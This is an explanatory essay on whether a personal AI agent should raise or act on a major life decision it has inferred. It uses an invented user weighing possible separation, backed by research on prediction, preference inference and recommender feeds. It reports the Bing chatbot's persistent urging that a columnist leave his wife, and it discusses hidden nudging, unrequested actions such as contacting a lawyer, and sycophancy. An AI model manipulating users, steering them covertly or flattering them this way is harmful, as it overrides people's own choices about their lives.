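# When an AI assistant should act on a life-changing preference its user never stated

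## The situation and what an assistant can do in it

An AI assistant is a program that answers questions and carries out tasks in ordinary language. Many assistants now remember past conversations and use them in later ones. Over months, an assistant can gather a good deal of information about a person's marriage, work and health, mostly from passing remarks. It may then infer that the user wants a large change they have never brought up, such as a divorce, a new job or a move. A want that the assistant attributes to the user based on behaviour or remarks is called an inferred preference, while a stated preference is one the user has put into words. There is no settled view on what an assistant should do with an inferred preference about something this big. The difficulty is partly about evidence and partly about who has the authority to decide.

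### Ana

Ana, an invented user, has used the same assistant for eight months. Early on she asked for help with poor sleep, and she has raised it several times since. She has asked for help wording apologies to her husband, without saying much about what she was apologising for. Later she wanted a new CV. In the past few weeks she has asked what flats rent for in another city, but she has never mentioned separation.

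Anyone who reads those four requests in a row will probably think of divorce, partly because they appear together. In the assistant's memory they are scattered among eight months of recipes, tax questions and birthday messages, and picking them out already takes a theory about what they have in common.

Other theories fit just as well. Ana may hate her job. She lies awake before work, comes home short-tempered and apologises for it, needs the CV to apply for other jobs, and is looking at rents where those jobs are. Or she and her husband may have agreed to move, which would explain both the rents and the CV, while the apologies would be normal for a couple under strain. Or her sister, who lives in that city, may have fallen ill. Ana sleeps badly because she is worried, keeps cancelling plans with her husband, and wants a short lease nearby and part-time work while she helps.

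Each story explains everything in the record, and some of them can be true together, but a wrong guess would do more harm in some cases than in others. If the assistant brings up a career change with a woman who is leaving her husband, it misses the point but does little harm, but if it brings up divorce with a woman whose sister is ill, she may well be hurt, and she may wonder what in her messages made her marriage seem to be ending.

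### Five responses

The assistant has five broad options. The table sets them out for the moment when Ana asks about rents.

| Response | What it means | What it would look like with Ana |
|---|---|---|
| Stay silent | Help with what the user asked and say nothing about the inferred decision | The assistant gives the rents by district and size |
| Ask | Put an open question that lets the user bring up the matter, without naming the decision | It gives the rents and asks what she is hoping to find there |
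| Name the decision | Say openly that the user may want to consider divorce, quitting or moving, and say what prompted the thought | It tells her that she may want to consider separating, and that the apologies and the rents prompted the thought |
| Nudge | Change the order, emphasis or default of what the user sees so that one choice becomes likelier, without removing any option | It puts flats for one person at the top, though she gave no size |
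| Act | Take a step in the world towards the decision | It writes to a divorce lawyer for an appointment |

The assistant can stay silent and still be very useful, since Ana gets everything she asked for. Asking is harder to do well than it looks, because she must be able to answer the question without discussing her marriage at all. A question like "Is everything all right at home?" would reveal the assistant's guess even though it doesn't mention divorce.

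Nudging is the least clearly defined of the five. A list of flats has to be in some order, and sorting it by price isn't an attempt to steer anyone towards separation. But if the assistant puts the one-bedroom flats first because it has inferred that Ana will be living alone, it is nudging her. Ana might not be able to tell the two lists apart.

For that reason it would be a mistake to rank the five options from mild to drastic. Naming the decision is more intrusive in the moment than nudging, but it lets Ana reply that the flat is for her sister's sake, which improves the assistant's record. If the assistant nudges her instead, she doesn't know it has made a guess, so she can't correct it. If she then clicks on a one-bedroom flat because it came first, the assistant may even take the click as confirmation.

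An assistant can also name a decision without recommending it, for example by telling Ana that she may want to consider separating and leaving the answer to her. Telling her that she should separate is a recommendation, whether the assistant says it gently or relentlessly.

### What Ana has just asked

How each response comes across depends a good deal on the request that came before it. There are three situations to keep apart.

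In the first, Ana asks directly whether she should leave her husband. She has raised the subject herself, so staying silent would be evasive, and the assistant faces the ordinary problem of giving good advice. People often ask assistants this kind of question. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) found that people sought personal guidance in roughly 6% of a large sample of conversations with its assistant Claude. Companies also have rules for answering such questions. Under OpenAI's *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), for example, ChatGPT should help a user think through a break-up without giving the answer. The assistant still has to infer some of what Ana wants, because she has asked whether to leave without saying that she wants to, and some people ask hoping to hear no.

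In the second situation, Ana asks about something adjacent, as she does in every request in her record. Such a request sometimes gives the assistant a natural opening to ask about her circumstances. The right answer about rents depends on how many people will live in the flat, so the assistant has a practical reason to ask, as any letting agent would. Ana can say "just me" if she wants to, and if she writes "two of us", the assistant has learnt something without burdening her. The apologies offer less room for questions. Asking what happened might improve the wording, but it also asks her to explain her marriage to get help with a short message.

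In the third situation, Ana asks nothing related to the matter. She wants a soup recipe, or she has not opened the app all day, and the assistant brings up her life unprompted. An assistant that only replies to messages can do this by changing the subject, while one that can start conversations can do it at any time.

### What Ana wants and what would be good for her

The claim that Ana wants to leave her husband is easy to confuse with the claim that she would be better off if she left. The first is about her preference, and the second is about her interest, meaning what would make her life go better, whether or not she wants it.

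Suppose that Ana does want to leave. For most of a year she has slept five hours a night because of an undiagnosed breathing disorder. Everything her husband does grates on her, and she imagines a flat of her own would be restful. If a doctor treated the disorder, she would be glad of the marriage again within a few months. If she left now, she would lose something she values and be worse off.

Now suppose she has never thought of leaving. The rents are for her sister and the CV is for the part-time work. She is fond of her husband and takes her vows seriously. But he belittles her, and she keeps apologising for things that were not her fault. She does not want to leave, but she would be better off if she did. Two years after a separation, she would be sleeping well and seeing her friends again.

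Both stories are easy to write because the writer decides how they end. The assistant has only the eight months of requests, which look the same in both stories.

The two claims also call for different evidence. If the assistant is wrong about what Ana wants, she can say so, and her answer is strong evidence, although people are sometimes undecided or unwilling to say. Her answer is much weaker evidence about whether she would be better off, because that depends on how two possible futures compare, and she has lived neither of them. A well-judged question can therefore correct a mistake about what she wants, but may not correct one about what would be better for her.

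The assistant can easily move from one claim to the other. It takes Ana's poor sleep as a sign that she is unhappy, her unhappiness as a reason to leave, and that reason as one she already holds. Each step needs its own evidence, and the record contains some for the first and very little for the others.

The assistant's reason for mentioning separation matters. If it does so because it thinks Ana is already considering separation, it is offering to help with a project of hers. If it does so because it thinks leaving would be good for her, whatever she wants, it is moving towards paternalism, or interfering with a person's choice for their own good. A single open remark hardly counts as interference, a nudge comes closer, and writing to a lawyer behind her back plainly is interference.

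Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, appeals to both ideas in Meta's August 2026 essay *The Future is for Everyone*. He promises everyone an agent that will work day and night to improve their "relationships, health, career" and much else. He also denies that there is one objective definition of the best life, and concludes that people should decide what matters in their own lives. These two commitments are compatible when the agent is helping with a training plan or a household budget. They may conflict in Ana's case, because improving her life could conceivably mean ending her marriage, and she has not voiced any decision about that.

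### Why the question is now practical

Older chatbots wait for a message and reply with text. ABC News' *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (2026) distinguishes chatbots, which answer questions and retrieve information, from agents, which can complete tasks such as reading a colleague's email, working out what the user would want to say, and sending the reply. In September 2026, two of the largest AI companies released personal agents for consumers.

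Meta launched Muse in the United States on September 8, for adults, and most of what it does is free. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026), it remembers what matters to a person, makes suggestions without being asked and acts on details the person mentioned only once. In Meta's domestic examples, Muse can turn a recipe video saved on Instagram into a shopping list, or recall what friends don't eat before it sends dinner invitations. The description doesn't limit Muse's memory to food, so it could also include a bad night's sleep that someone mentioned once.

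OpenAI followed on September 29 with Dots, agents inside ChatGPT that each have their own cloud computer and keep working after the user closes the app. On December 2 the company extended them from its $100-a-month plan to its $20 plan and brought them to the UK, Switzerland and the European Economic Area. *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) reports that a Dot can browse the web, send email and make purchases, depending on which accounts the user lets it access. It can also draw on what ChatGPT remembers about a user's work, according to *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide* (Keverenge, 2026). OpenAI's own announcement, *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, promises that Dots will "find ways to help before you ask".

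OpenAI advertises a use that closely resembles Ana's case. A user gives a Dot a budget and a list of requirements, and the Dot watches apartment listings and reports when it finds a match. If Ana asked such an agent about rents, her question could turn into a search that sends her flats for weeks, and someone or something would have to choose which ones.

*OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* (Keverenge, 2026) describes a demonstration from the September launch in which a Dot notices its user working through dinner, checks the calendar and proposes two deliveries with prices. The user picks one, and the Dot waits for approval before it places the order. The user never mentioned being hungry; the agent inferred the want and raised it unasked. If it guessed wrong about dinner, the user would dismiss a message and go back to work. An agent could follow the same steps to raise the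 possibility of separation, where a wrong guess could be much more serious.

Both companies have put controls on their agents. Muse checks with the user before it sends an email or buys anything, and a second program on the same machine has to approve whatever Muse sends to the internet. Users can also tell Muse to forget particular things. Dots users approve every purchase and can set rules that block other actions or require approval for them, and a Dot's unprompted background research uses read-only tools. These controls are sensible, but they apply almost entirely to the last of the five responses. If they work as described, Muse will not write to a lawyer without Ana's consent. They do much less to stop an agent from asking about her marriage, naming separation, or putting the one-bedroom flats first, because it can do all of that in a message to Ana herself. An agent with read-only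 tools could still look up divorce lawyers and show her the names.

### The Bing chatbot and Kevin Roose

A chatbot has already told a man to leave his wife, and that is likely to affect how people judge any assistant that brings up separation. In February 2023, Microsoft was testing a chatbot in its search engine Bing. Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at *The New York Times*, talked to it for two hours on the evening of Valentine's Day, as he recalled a year later in *What happened next when a chatbot told me to leave my wife*. The chatbot called itself Sydney, a codename from its development. In his first account for the paper, *A Conversation With Bing's Chatbot Left Me Deeply Unsettled*, Roose wrote that it declared its love for him "out of nowhere", then tried to convince him that he was unhappy in his marriage and should leave his wife to be with it.

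Mind Matters' *Love at First Click?* (2023) reproduces a passage in which Roose told the chatbot that he was happily married and tried repeatedly to change the subject. When he mentioned the pleasant Valentine's dinner he had just had with his wife, the chatbot replied that the dinner had been boring and that the couple did not love each other. Its only source of information about the dinner was Roose. McGregor's *How to Understand Large Language Models through Improv* (2023) uses improvised theatre to explain the log, which seems to fit it better than the idea that the program had assessed his marriage.

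Ana's case differs from Roose's because he had stated a preference, which the chatbot directly contradicted, while she has said nothing either way. The chatbot also had only one evening's conversation to go on, while Ana's assistant has eight months of requests that do call for some explanation. And the chatbot went far beyond naming a decision: it recommended that Roose leave his wife for it, and persisted for much of an hour. That was clearly wrong, even without a theory of inferred preferences. Ana's assistant might be right about her, and it might mention the matter once, kindly, and give its reasons. If she had told it in the third month that she was happily married, her case would be much closer to his.

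## How an assistant infers a wish nobody stated, and how often it would be wrong

Ana's assistant has guessed from eight months of requests that she may be thinking about separation. A careful guess of this kind can still be wrong four times out of five. The error rate depends less on the assistant's intelligence than on how few people in Ana's position are thinking of leaving.

### From four requests to a probability

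The assistant first needs a way to pick signals out of the record. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026) suggests one way to do this. (LLM stands for large language model, the kind of program inside ChatGPT.) The study's software took up to 100 of a participant's recent ChatGPT conversations, with at most four messages from each, and drafted propositions about the person's relationships, goals, habits and health. A stronger model then merged, weakened or strengthened these propositions. In Ana's case, the signals are the poor sleep, the apologies, the CV and the rents.

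The assistant then considers what could explain those signals: she wants to leave her marriage, she hates her job, the couple has agreed to move, or her sister is ill. To compare these explanations, it needs a base rate, which is how common something is in a group before anyone looks at the individual. It also needs to know how often the signals appear among people who are considering separation and among everyone else.

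Nobody has measured these numbers for Ana, so the ones here are only illustrative. Suppose that 4% of similar users are seriously weighing separation, and that all four signals appear in the records of 60% of them. Suppose the signals also appear for 10% of the rest, who are job-hunting, moving house or looking after relatives. The probability that a user with the signals is weighing separation is then

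(0.04 × 0.60) / (0.04 × 0.60 + 0.96 × 0.10) = 0.024 / 0.120 = 20%.

The same sum for a million users looks like this:

| | Signals present | Signals absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighing separation | 24,000 | 16,000 | 40,000 |
| Not weighing it | 96,000 | 864,000 | 960,000 |
| Total | 120,000 | 880,000 | 1,000,000 |

An assistant that flagged everyone with the signals would be right about 24,000 people and wrong about 96,000. The 96,000 are false positives, meaning the assistant infers a wish that the user does not have. It would also miss 16,000 people who are weighing separation. The signals raise the probability that a user is weighing separation from 4% to 20%. Whether 20% is enough to justify saying anything depends on how much harm a wrong guess would do.

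The result changes a good deal with the inputs. If the base rate were 2%, it would be 11%, and at 8% it would be 34%. For the result to reach 50% at a base rate of 4%, signals that appear for 60% of the people weighing separation would have to appear for only 2.5% of everyone else, and few everyday requests are that distinctive.

Even an assistant that appears to do the calculation properly can get it wrong by counting the same evidence twice. It might take "married people looking at flats in another city" as its group of similar users, which would give a higher base rate, and then count the request about rents again as a signal. Or it might treat the four requests as independent. If each were three times as common among people weighing separation, multiplying the four ratios would give 81 and raise the probability to 77%. But someone looking for work in another city needs both a CV and a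 flat there, so once the assistant has seen the CV request, the request about rents adds much less than a factor of three.

A subtler mistake is to choose the pattern after reading the record. An assistant that searches eight months of messages for any sign of divorce, resignation or emigration will find something for many users. The 10% in the calculation applies only to a pattern chosen beforehand.

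### Why behaviour alone cannot fix a preference

The calculation also assumes that someone knows which users are really considering separation, since nobody could arrive at the 60% or the 10% without knowing that. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that an assistant could not work this out just by watching people, however long it watched.

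They describe a person with two unknowns. A reward function, *R*, represents what the person wants by assigning a value to every action in every situation. A planner, *p*, turns those wants into conduct, and includes the person's good sense, biases and blunders. The observer sees only the conduct, or policy, written *π*. A planner and reward function fit the person if *p*(*R*) = *π*. Their first theorem is that for any conduct and any reward function, some planner produces that conduct from that reward function. They prove this in one line, by choosing the planner that produces the conduct no matter what the person wants.

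Ana apologises after quarrels and stays with her husband. She may value the marriage and be acting sensibly to protect it, or she may want to leave but stay and keep the peace because she overestimates how hard it would be to live alone. Both explanations predict the same next message. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already predicts the person's conduct perfectly, so further observation would add nothing.

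Preferring the simpler hypothesis, the usual remedy in science, fails here too. When simplicity is measured by the length of the shortest program that describes the pair, some absurd pairs are among the simplest. One describes a person who wants nothing and just happens to act this way. Another describes a woman who wants the opposite of everything she works for and plans so perversely that she always works against herself. These two reversals cancel out, so her behavior is the same, and they add almost nothing to the length of the program.

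Nobody would believe that about Ana, because people share assumptions about what humans tend to want and which mistakes they tend to make. These assumptions let people infer each other's wishes in daily life despite the theorem. Armstrong and Mindermann call them normative and show that observation alone cannot supply them. An assistant trained on human writing has presumably picked up many of the same assumptions, so the perverse Ana is not much of a concern.

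The two accounts that a sensible friend could accept are the problem. An assistant that assumes people stay in marriages out of fear can interpret every sign of commitment as more fear. If Ana books an anniversary dinner, it can conclude that she is placating her husband. Nothing she does will correct the assistant, because its assumption explains all her conduct. Even a plain statement from Ana formally counts as conduct, so it helps only if the assistant assumes that she generally means what she says. That seems a much safer assumption than any theory of why she stays.

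### How predictable lives have proved

Events are easier to check than wishes, and researchers have run large contests to test how well anyone can predict them. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) describes one such contest, the Fragile Families Challenge. In it, 160 teams used data on 4,242 American families, with 12,942 variables per family covering a child's life from birth to age nine, to predict six outcomes at age fifteen. On a scale where 0 means guessing the average for everyone and 1 means perfect prediction, the best entries scored about 0.2 for school grades and material hardship. They scored about 0.05 for the child's grit and for whether the family was evicted, the main carer lost a job, or the main carer took job training. A basic model with four variables did almost as well as the best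 entries.

*The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach* points out that this scale is awkward for rare yes-or-no events. In the data that teams trained on, 6% of families had been evicted and 21% had seen a layoff, so the scores for the two events are hard to compare. The pattern of errors is easier to interpret. For eviction, layoff and job training, the errors were small for families that did not experience the event and large for families that did. Most couples likewise do not separate in any given year.

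*The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks* (Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues, 2024) uses interviews with 40 of the families to investigate why the predictions were so poor. It splits the error into two parts. Learning error arises when a model misjudges the average outcome for people who look the same in the data. Irreducible error is the spread of outcomes among those people, and a better algorithm can't remove it. One girl's father died after the last measurements, and her grades then collapsed. Another girl had ticked "not very close" when the survey asked about her mother, but in the interview she described a mother who fought with her and sometimes called the police on her.

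A chat assistant might do better than a survey with the second girl, because she could have told it about the police. But neither could know about a death that has not happened yet. Of the two claims about Ana, the first concerns what she wants today, which already exists even if it is well hidden, but whether she would be better off in two years depends partly on events that nobody can observe now.

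A newer contest comes closer to a decision as private as Ana's. *Births are difficult to predict* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) reports how 147 researchers tried to predict which Dutch residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child within three years. Some models used government registers covering the whole population, about 6 million people in this age range. The best of these found 64% of the people who went on to have a child and wrongly flagged 9% of those who didn't. These rates are very close to the illustrative 60% and 10% in Ana's sum, so the sum doesn't unfairly understate the assistant's accuracy. Births were fairly common in the group, at 15%, so 55% of the people the model flagged did have a child. At Ana's base rate of 4%, a model with the same error rates would be right for about 23% of the people it flagged.

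Other models in the contest used a survey of only 1,382 people. The best of these did much better, with 91% of the people it flagged having a child. Some of the gap arose because the survey sample contained more births, at 22%. But the survey had also asked people whether they intended to have children, and when. Sivak and colleagues scored models on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that rewards both finding the real cases and raising few false alarms. The best survey model reached 0.76. A model that used only the stated intention reached 0.64, and only 38% of the survey entries beat it. When the organisers removed the intention question from two of the models, performance fell substantially. The best register model gained almost nothing when the data grew beyond 100,000 people.

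So one answer from the person gave most of the predictive accuracy of a long questionnaire. Ana's assistant has never asked her whether she wants a divorce. It has something closer to the registers, a long record that she did not create to explain herself. But people find it easier to tell a survey that they want a baby than to tell anyone that they want a divorce, so asking Ana might well improve the prediction less.

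### What predicts a break-up

The largest study of relationships had far better data than an assistant gets. In *Machine learning uncovers the most robust self-report predictors of relationship quality*, Joel, Eastwick and colleagues (2020) combined 43 datasets on 11,196 couples. The couples filled in questionnaires about themselves and each other, then did so again, typically a year or two later. A person's own judgements of the relationship, such as how committed the partner seemed, explained up to 45% of the variation in satisfaction at the start of the study and up to 18% at the end. No combination of measures explained more than 5% of the change in satisfaction over time.

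Even the 45% is less impressive than it looks, because the models were partly predicting satisfaction from measures that reflect satisfaction itself. Couples who score well on one measure of a relationship tend to score well on all of them. Kim, Joel and colleagues (2026) found in *Predicting relationship quality with itself?* that a single general factor captured most of the variance in 34 common measures. Joel and colleagues had seen part of this problem, so they left out trust, intimacy, love and passion as predictors.

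Ana's record contains hardly any of the good predictors. She has never said whether her husband seems committed to her, or whether she feels lucky to have him. The assistant knows that she sleeps badly and may guess at her mood. Facts about the individual, such as depression and general life satisfaction, explained 19% of the variation in current relationship satisfaction when people reported them on proper questionnaires. A few remarks about insomnia must explain less. Dissatisfaction is also only loosely connected to wanting to leave.

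A small study suggests that the assistant may also be looking at the wrong moments. Hilpert, Vowels and colleagues (2023), in *Emotion dynamic patterns between intimate relationship partners predict their separation*, recorded 101 couples' emotions during a pleasant conversation and an unpleasant one. Two years later, 17 couples had split up. Emotions in the pleasant conversation predicted which ones, but emotions in the unpleasant conversation did not. The study was exploratory and included only 17 break-ups, so this could easily be a fluke. If the result holds up, it weakens any inference from apologies.

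The most encouraging evidence that an assistant could infer an unstated wish comes from everyday language. In *Evidence of an impending breakup may exist in everyday conversation*, Seraj, Pennebaker and Blackburn (2021) followed 6,803 people who had posted in a Reddit forum about break-ups, and read over a million of their posts, including ones about cooking or sport. Up to three months before the break-up, people began to use "I" more often, and their language became more personal and less analytical. Ana's soup recipes might therefore contain a relevant clue.

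But everyone in that group had a break-up to write about. The study shows how often the changes appear among people whose relationships end, which corresponds to the 60% in Ana's sum, but it can't be used to estimate the 10%. There is reason to think that figure would be high. Seraj and colleagues mention that people with depression or anxiety also use more "I"-words. According to UT Austin's *use of pronouns may show signs of an impeding breakup* (2021), the researchers found similar but weaker patterns in people going through upheavals unrelated to a relationship, which would presumably include a sister's illness.

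### What language models infer from chat histories

All of this research either predates today's assistants or relies on other kinds of data. A modern language model interprets conversation far better than a program that counts words, so it might infer more from the same record. The tests from 2025 and 2026 had mixed results.

Testing is difficult because real chat histories don't record the user's true preferences, and the same history can fit several different states of the user (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026). *HorizonBench* therefore uses 360 invented users with known preferences and six months of generated conversation for each. At some point a life event changes what the user wants, and the user mentions the event without stating the new preference. One simulated user likes open-ended philosophical discussion but wants direct answers after she becomes a chief executive. The model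 then has to choose which of five replies suits her now.

The best of the 25 models in the main test chose correctly 52.8% of the time, against 20% for guessing. All 25 picked the outdated preference more often than they would have if their errors were spread evenly across the wrong answers. Li and colleagues made the questions hard by keeping only those that five models got wrong without the history. Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, scored 28.5% and 63.5% on a set of 200 questions about changed preferences. Giving them only the relevant conversations did not help, but adding one sentence in which the user stated the change raised their accuracy by 22 and 11 percentage points respectively.

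These users were simulated, and a preference for direct answers is very different from a wish to divorce, so the result is limited evidence about someone like Ana. Still, it agrees with the finding on Dutch births, where a short statement from the person also supplied information that the models could not extract from the record. Li and colleagues also followed 160 real people for 13 weeks to see how often events change everyday preferences. After 17.5% of planned life events, at least two of the six preferences a person had linked to the event changed sharply. An assistant that assumed every new job or illness had changed what a person wants would therefore be wrong most of the time.

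*PersonaMem-v2* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) tested slightly older models on preferences that simulated users revealed in passing, for example while asking for help with an email. The models were right 37–48% of the time. They did worse when the preference went against the stereotype for that kind of person, which suggests that they were relying on what is typical. They also did worse when they had to distinguish the user's preferences from someone else's. An assistant could easily confuse the two if Ana were asking about rents for her sister.

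Personality seems no easier to infer. *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real World Conversations?* (2025) compared models' readings of real conversations with personality questionnaires. The best correlation on items such as being reserved, being outgoing or finding fault with others was 0.17, where 1 would be perfect agreement. But *Large language models predict cognition and education* found that models could predict both outcomes from childhood essays by people born in Britain in 1958 about as well as, or better than, genetic data or expert assessment. Vocabulary and sentence structure probably reveal a good deal about schooling even when the writer doesn't intend it, whereas a writer can choose not to mention wanting to leave a husband.

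Assistants make inferences about people's inner lives. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,050 memory entries from volunteers' ChatGPT accounts. ChatGPT had created 96% of them without a direct request, and 52% contained psychological information, such as a person's fears or intentions. The user's own words directly supported 84% of the entries. But an assistant could still, months later, draw the wrong conclusion from an accurate memory such as "Ana often apologises to her husband".

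Better models will probably make these inferences more accurate. If a model could distinguish job-hunters and carers from people weighing separation well enough to halve the 10% false-positive rate in Ana's calculation, the probability that a flagged user is weighing separation would rise from 20% to 33%. About two in three flagged users would still be false positives.

### Hearing one side of a marriage

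Ana's assistant never hears from her husband, but his view would probably add little to its estimate of what she wants. Joel and colleagues found that a partner's answers added almost nothing to predictions of a person's satisfaction once the model included that person's own view of the relationship. If Ana feels that her husband has lost interest, that feeling counts towards a wish to leave, even if he is devoted to her.

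It matters much more for whether she would be better off. That depends on what he is actually like, why they quarrel and whether he would change, and the assistant has only the account of Ana, who has a stake in the matter. Even if she is fair to him, what she tells the assistant can be skewed, because people ask for help when something has gone wrong and seldom when they have had a pleasant evening.

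Suppose one in five of Ana's evenings at home is bad, and she mentions 80% of the bad evenings and 10% of the good ones to the assistant. Out of 100 evenings, she mentions 16 of the 20 bad ones and 8 of the 80 good ones, so two-thirds of the evenings in the assistant's record are bad. After 1,000 evenings, the record contains 160 bad evenings and 80 good ones, and the share is still two-thirds. More data reduces the random noise but not the bias. If anything, the assistant is worse off, because having ten times as much evidence may make it more confident in the wrong figure. It could correct the figure if it knew how often Ana mentions each kind of evening, but it can't learn that from the record.

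People can also have troubles they don't mention. *Inspecting Vulnerability to Depression From Social Media Affect* looked at 77 users of the Chinese platform Weibo who had reported a stressful life event in a survey. Only about 10% of them had mentioned it in a post. People may be franker with an assistant than in public, but an assistant can't assume that a marriage is fine because it has heard no complaints.

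A long history may also change how the assistant treats the person. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) found that context from the same user often makes models more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. Its main analysis dealt with political explanations, and it notes that researchers have barely studied whether models also mirror users' views in personal advice. If they do, an assistant that has spent months helping Ana apologise might start to reflect her view of the quarrels, adding its own slant to a record that was already one-sided. This feedback would be stronger if the assistant also learned from what she clicks, as recommendation feeds do.

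### Inferred facts in privacy law

In the European Union, a guess about Ana is generally personal data, because the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any information relating to an identifiable person, including opinions. California's privacy law expressly covers inferences that a business draws to build a profile of a consumer. The GDPR also has stricter rules for "special categories" of data, among them health, religion and sexual orientation, which a company may process only on limited grounds such as explicit consent. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that these stricter rules also apply to data from which such facts can be inferred. In that case, a partner's name could disclose someone's sexual orientation.

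Dash and colleagues found special-category data, most often about health, in 7% of the ChatGPT memories they examined, and 54% of their participants had at least one such entry. These figures are approximate because the entries were labeled by a language model, whose labels matched those of human annotators 74% of the time. Under OpenAI's policy, ChatGPT should not store such information unless the user asks. The participants had obtained their histories through the GDPR's right of access, which Ana could also use if she lives in the EU.

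The GDPR's special categories of data include health data, such as a sleep disorder, but not a wish to divorce. A company may therefore face stricter limits on storing data about Ana's insomnia than on storing a guess that she wants to leave her husband.

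## What recommender systems show about acting on inferred wants

For about a decade, social media feeds have acted on the inferred wants of billions of people, mostly without asking them. A feed can only nudge people by choosing what they see first whenever they open the app, while an AI assistant could also raise a decision with them or contact a lawyer. Researchers have studied feeds closely enough to show what tends to go wrong when a company assumes that what people do is what they want.

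### From clicks to a feed

A recommender system is a program that selects and orders items, such as recent posts, for each user. It predicts what the user would do on seeing each candidate item. In April 2023, Twitter's system predicted ten kinds of reaction, including replying, reposting and staying on a post for at least two minutes, according to *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023). The program combines its predictions into a score for each item, puts the highest-scoring items at the top and records what the user does next. Those reactions, which the industry calls engagement, feed the next round of predictions, and no one checks whether the user wanted the item.

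The Washington Post tried to measure how a feed responds to a single video, using the viewing histories of nearly 900 American TikTok users. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *TikTok's mental health 'rabbit hole'?* (2025) reports that users had to skip an average of 1.3 videos to undo the effect of watching one about cats or politics, and 2.2 for one about mental health. Watching clips about romantic relationships also made mental health videos more likely to appear. TikTok disputes the method, and viewing histories can't fully separate the effect of one video from everything else the user did that day. But if the figures are roughly right, Ana could watch one video about an unhappy couple out of curiosity and then have to skip others to get rid of the subject.

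### An impulsive self and a reflective one

A company could build its feed purely for its users' benefit and still serve them badly. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) shows this with a model that leaves out profit. The paper compares the company to a party host who sees that a guest has emptied a bowl of crisps. The guest may love crisps, or may be hoping someone will take the bowl away.

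Each user in the model has two selves. The impulsive self reacts to the item on the screen and, with probability *p*, moves the user on to the next item without considering whether to stop. Otherwise the reflective self decides whether to continue. An item is worth *v* on average to the reflective self, and the time it takes would be worth *W* elsewhere. After each item, the reflective self wants to continue with probability *q*. Once it no longer wants to, it gets nothing from further items.

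A session therefore has two stretches. The reflective self stays interested for 1/(1 − *q*) items on average and gains *v* − *W* from each. The impulsive self then keeps the session going for another *p*/(1 − *p*) items, each of which wastes time worth *W*. Adding the two stretches gives

expected session length = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

expected benefit = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*).

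If the benefit would be negative, the reflective self doesn't open the app at all. With *v* = 2, *W* = 1 and *q* = 0.9, the results are:

| Chance that an item hooks the impulsive self (*p*) | Expected session length, in items | Expected benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 19 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 0 (the user stays away) | 0 |

The company can observe session length but not benefit. As it picks more gripping items, sessions almost double to 19 items while the benefit falls by nine-tenths to 1, and then the user abruptly quits. Sessions would also reach 19 items if nothing hooked the impulsive self and the company found material that held the reflective self's interest for longer, with *q* at about 0.95, but the benefit would then be 19. The company therefore can't infer the benefit from session length alone.

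Kleinberg and colleagues treat the reflective self's preferences as the user's real ones. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that observation alone cannot supply this kind of normative assumption. The assumption is reasonable for crisps, but it is harder to tell which of Ana's selves is looking at flats. She might be daydreaming when she scrolls through listings at midnight, or she might be making a plan that she hasn't dared to tell anyone about.

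### What Twitter's ranking amplified

In a 2025 audit of Twitter's ranking, published in *PNAS Nexus*, Milli and colleagues wanted to separate what users choose from what the ranking adds. Over two weeks in February 2023, 806 American users installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets the ranking would have shown them. The researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from accounts each user followed. Participants then viewed both sets in random order and reported how each tweet made them feel and whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

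The ranked tweets expressed more anger than the newest ones, by 0.47 standard deviations (SD, a measure of how widely scores spread). Among political tweets, the ranked ones were more partisan and more hostile to the other side, by 0.24 SD each, and they left readers feeling worse about their political opponents. Even so, readers reported that the ranked tweets made them feel a little happier.

Overall, participants said they wanted the ranked tweets slightly more than the newest ones (by 0.06 SD), but they wanted the ranked political tweets less than the newest political ones (by 0.18 SD). Twitter's own experiments had found that the ranking made people spend more time on the site. Engagement was therefore a poor guide to what people said they wanted in politics and a passable one elsewhere. It is probably also a poor guide to what someone in a troubled marriage wants, because both subjects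 involve strong feelings.

Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) found something similar after Twitter became X, in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*. They surveyed 715 users about 19 basic values and compared the answers with the users' feeds. According to Stanford Report's *How ‘For You’ feeds amplify outrage* (2026), posts that conflicted with a person's values were more likely to reach the algorithmic feed than posts that matched them, because people often respond to what offends them.

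One remedy is to rank by what people say they want. Milli and colleagues simulated this by re-sorting each person's twenty or so tweets according to their answers and keeping the top ten. The resulting feed was less angry, partisan and hostile than Twitter's. But nearly all of the improvement came from removing tweets by the reader's opponents and attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on opponents stayed about as common. Breaking ties in favour of less hostile tweets avoided much of this problem, though the researchers had very few tweets to choose from and half of those came from the engagement ranking.

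Ana would face the same side effect. If she rated an assistant's remarks about her marriage, she might well approve of those that supported her side in a quarrel and reject those that explained her husband's. An assistant that followed her ratings would respect her stated preferences about what to read, but it could also leave her with a worse picture of the man she was deciding about.

### How a system can produce the wish it detects

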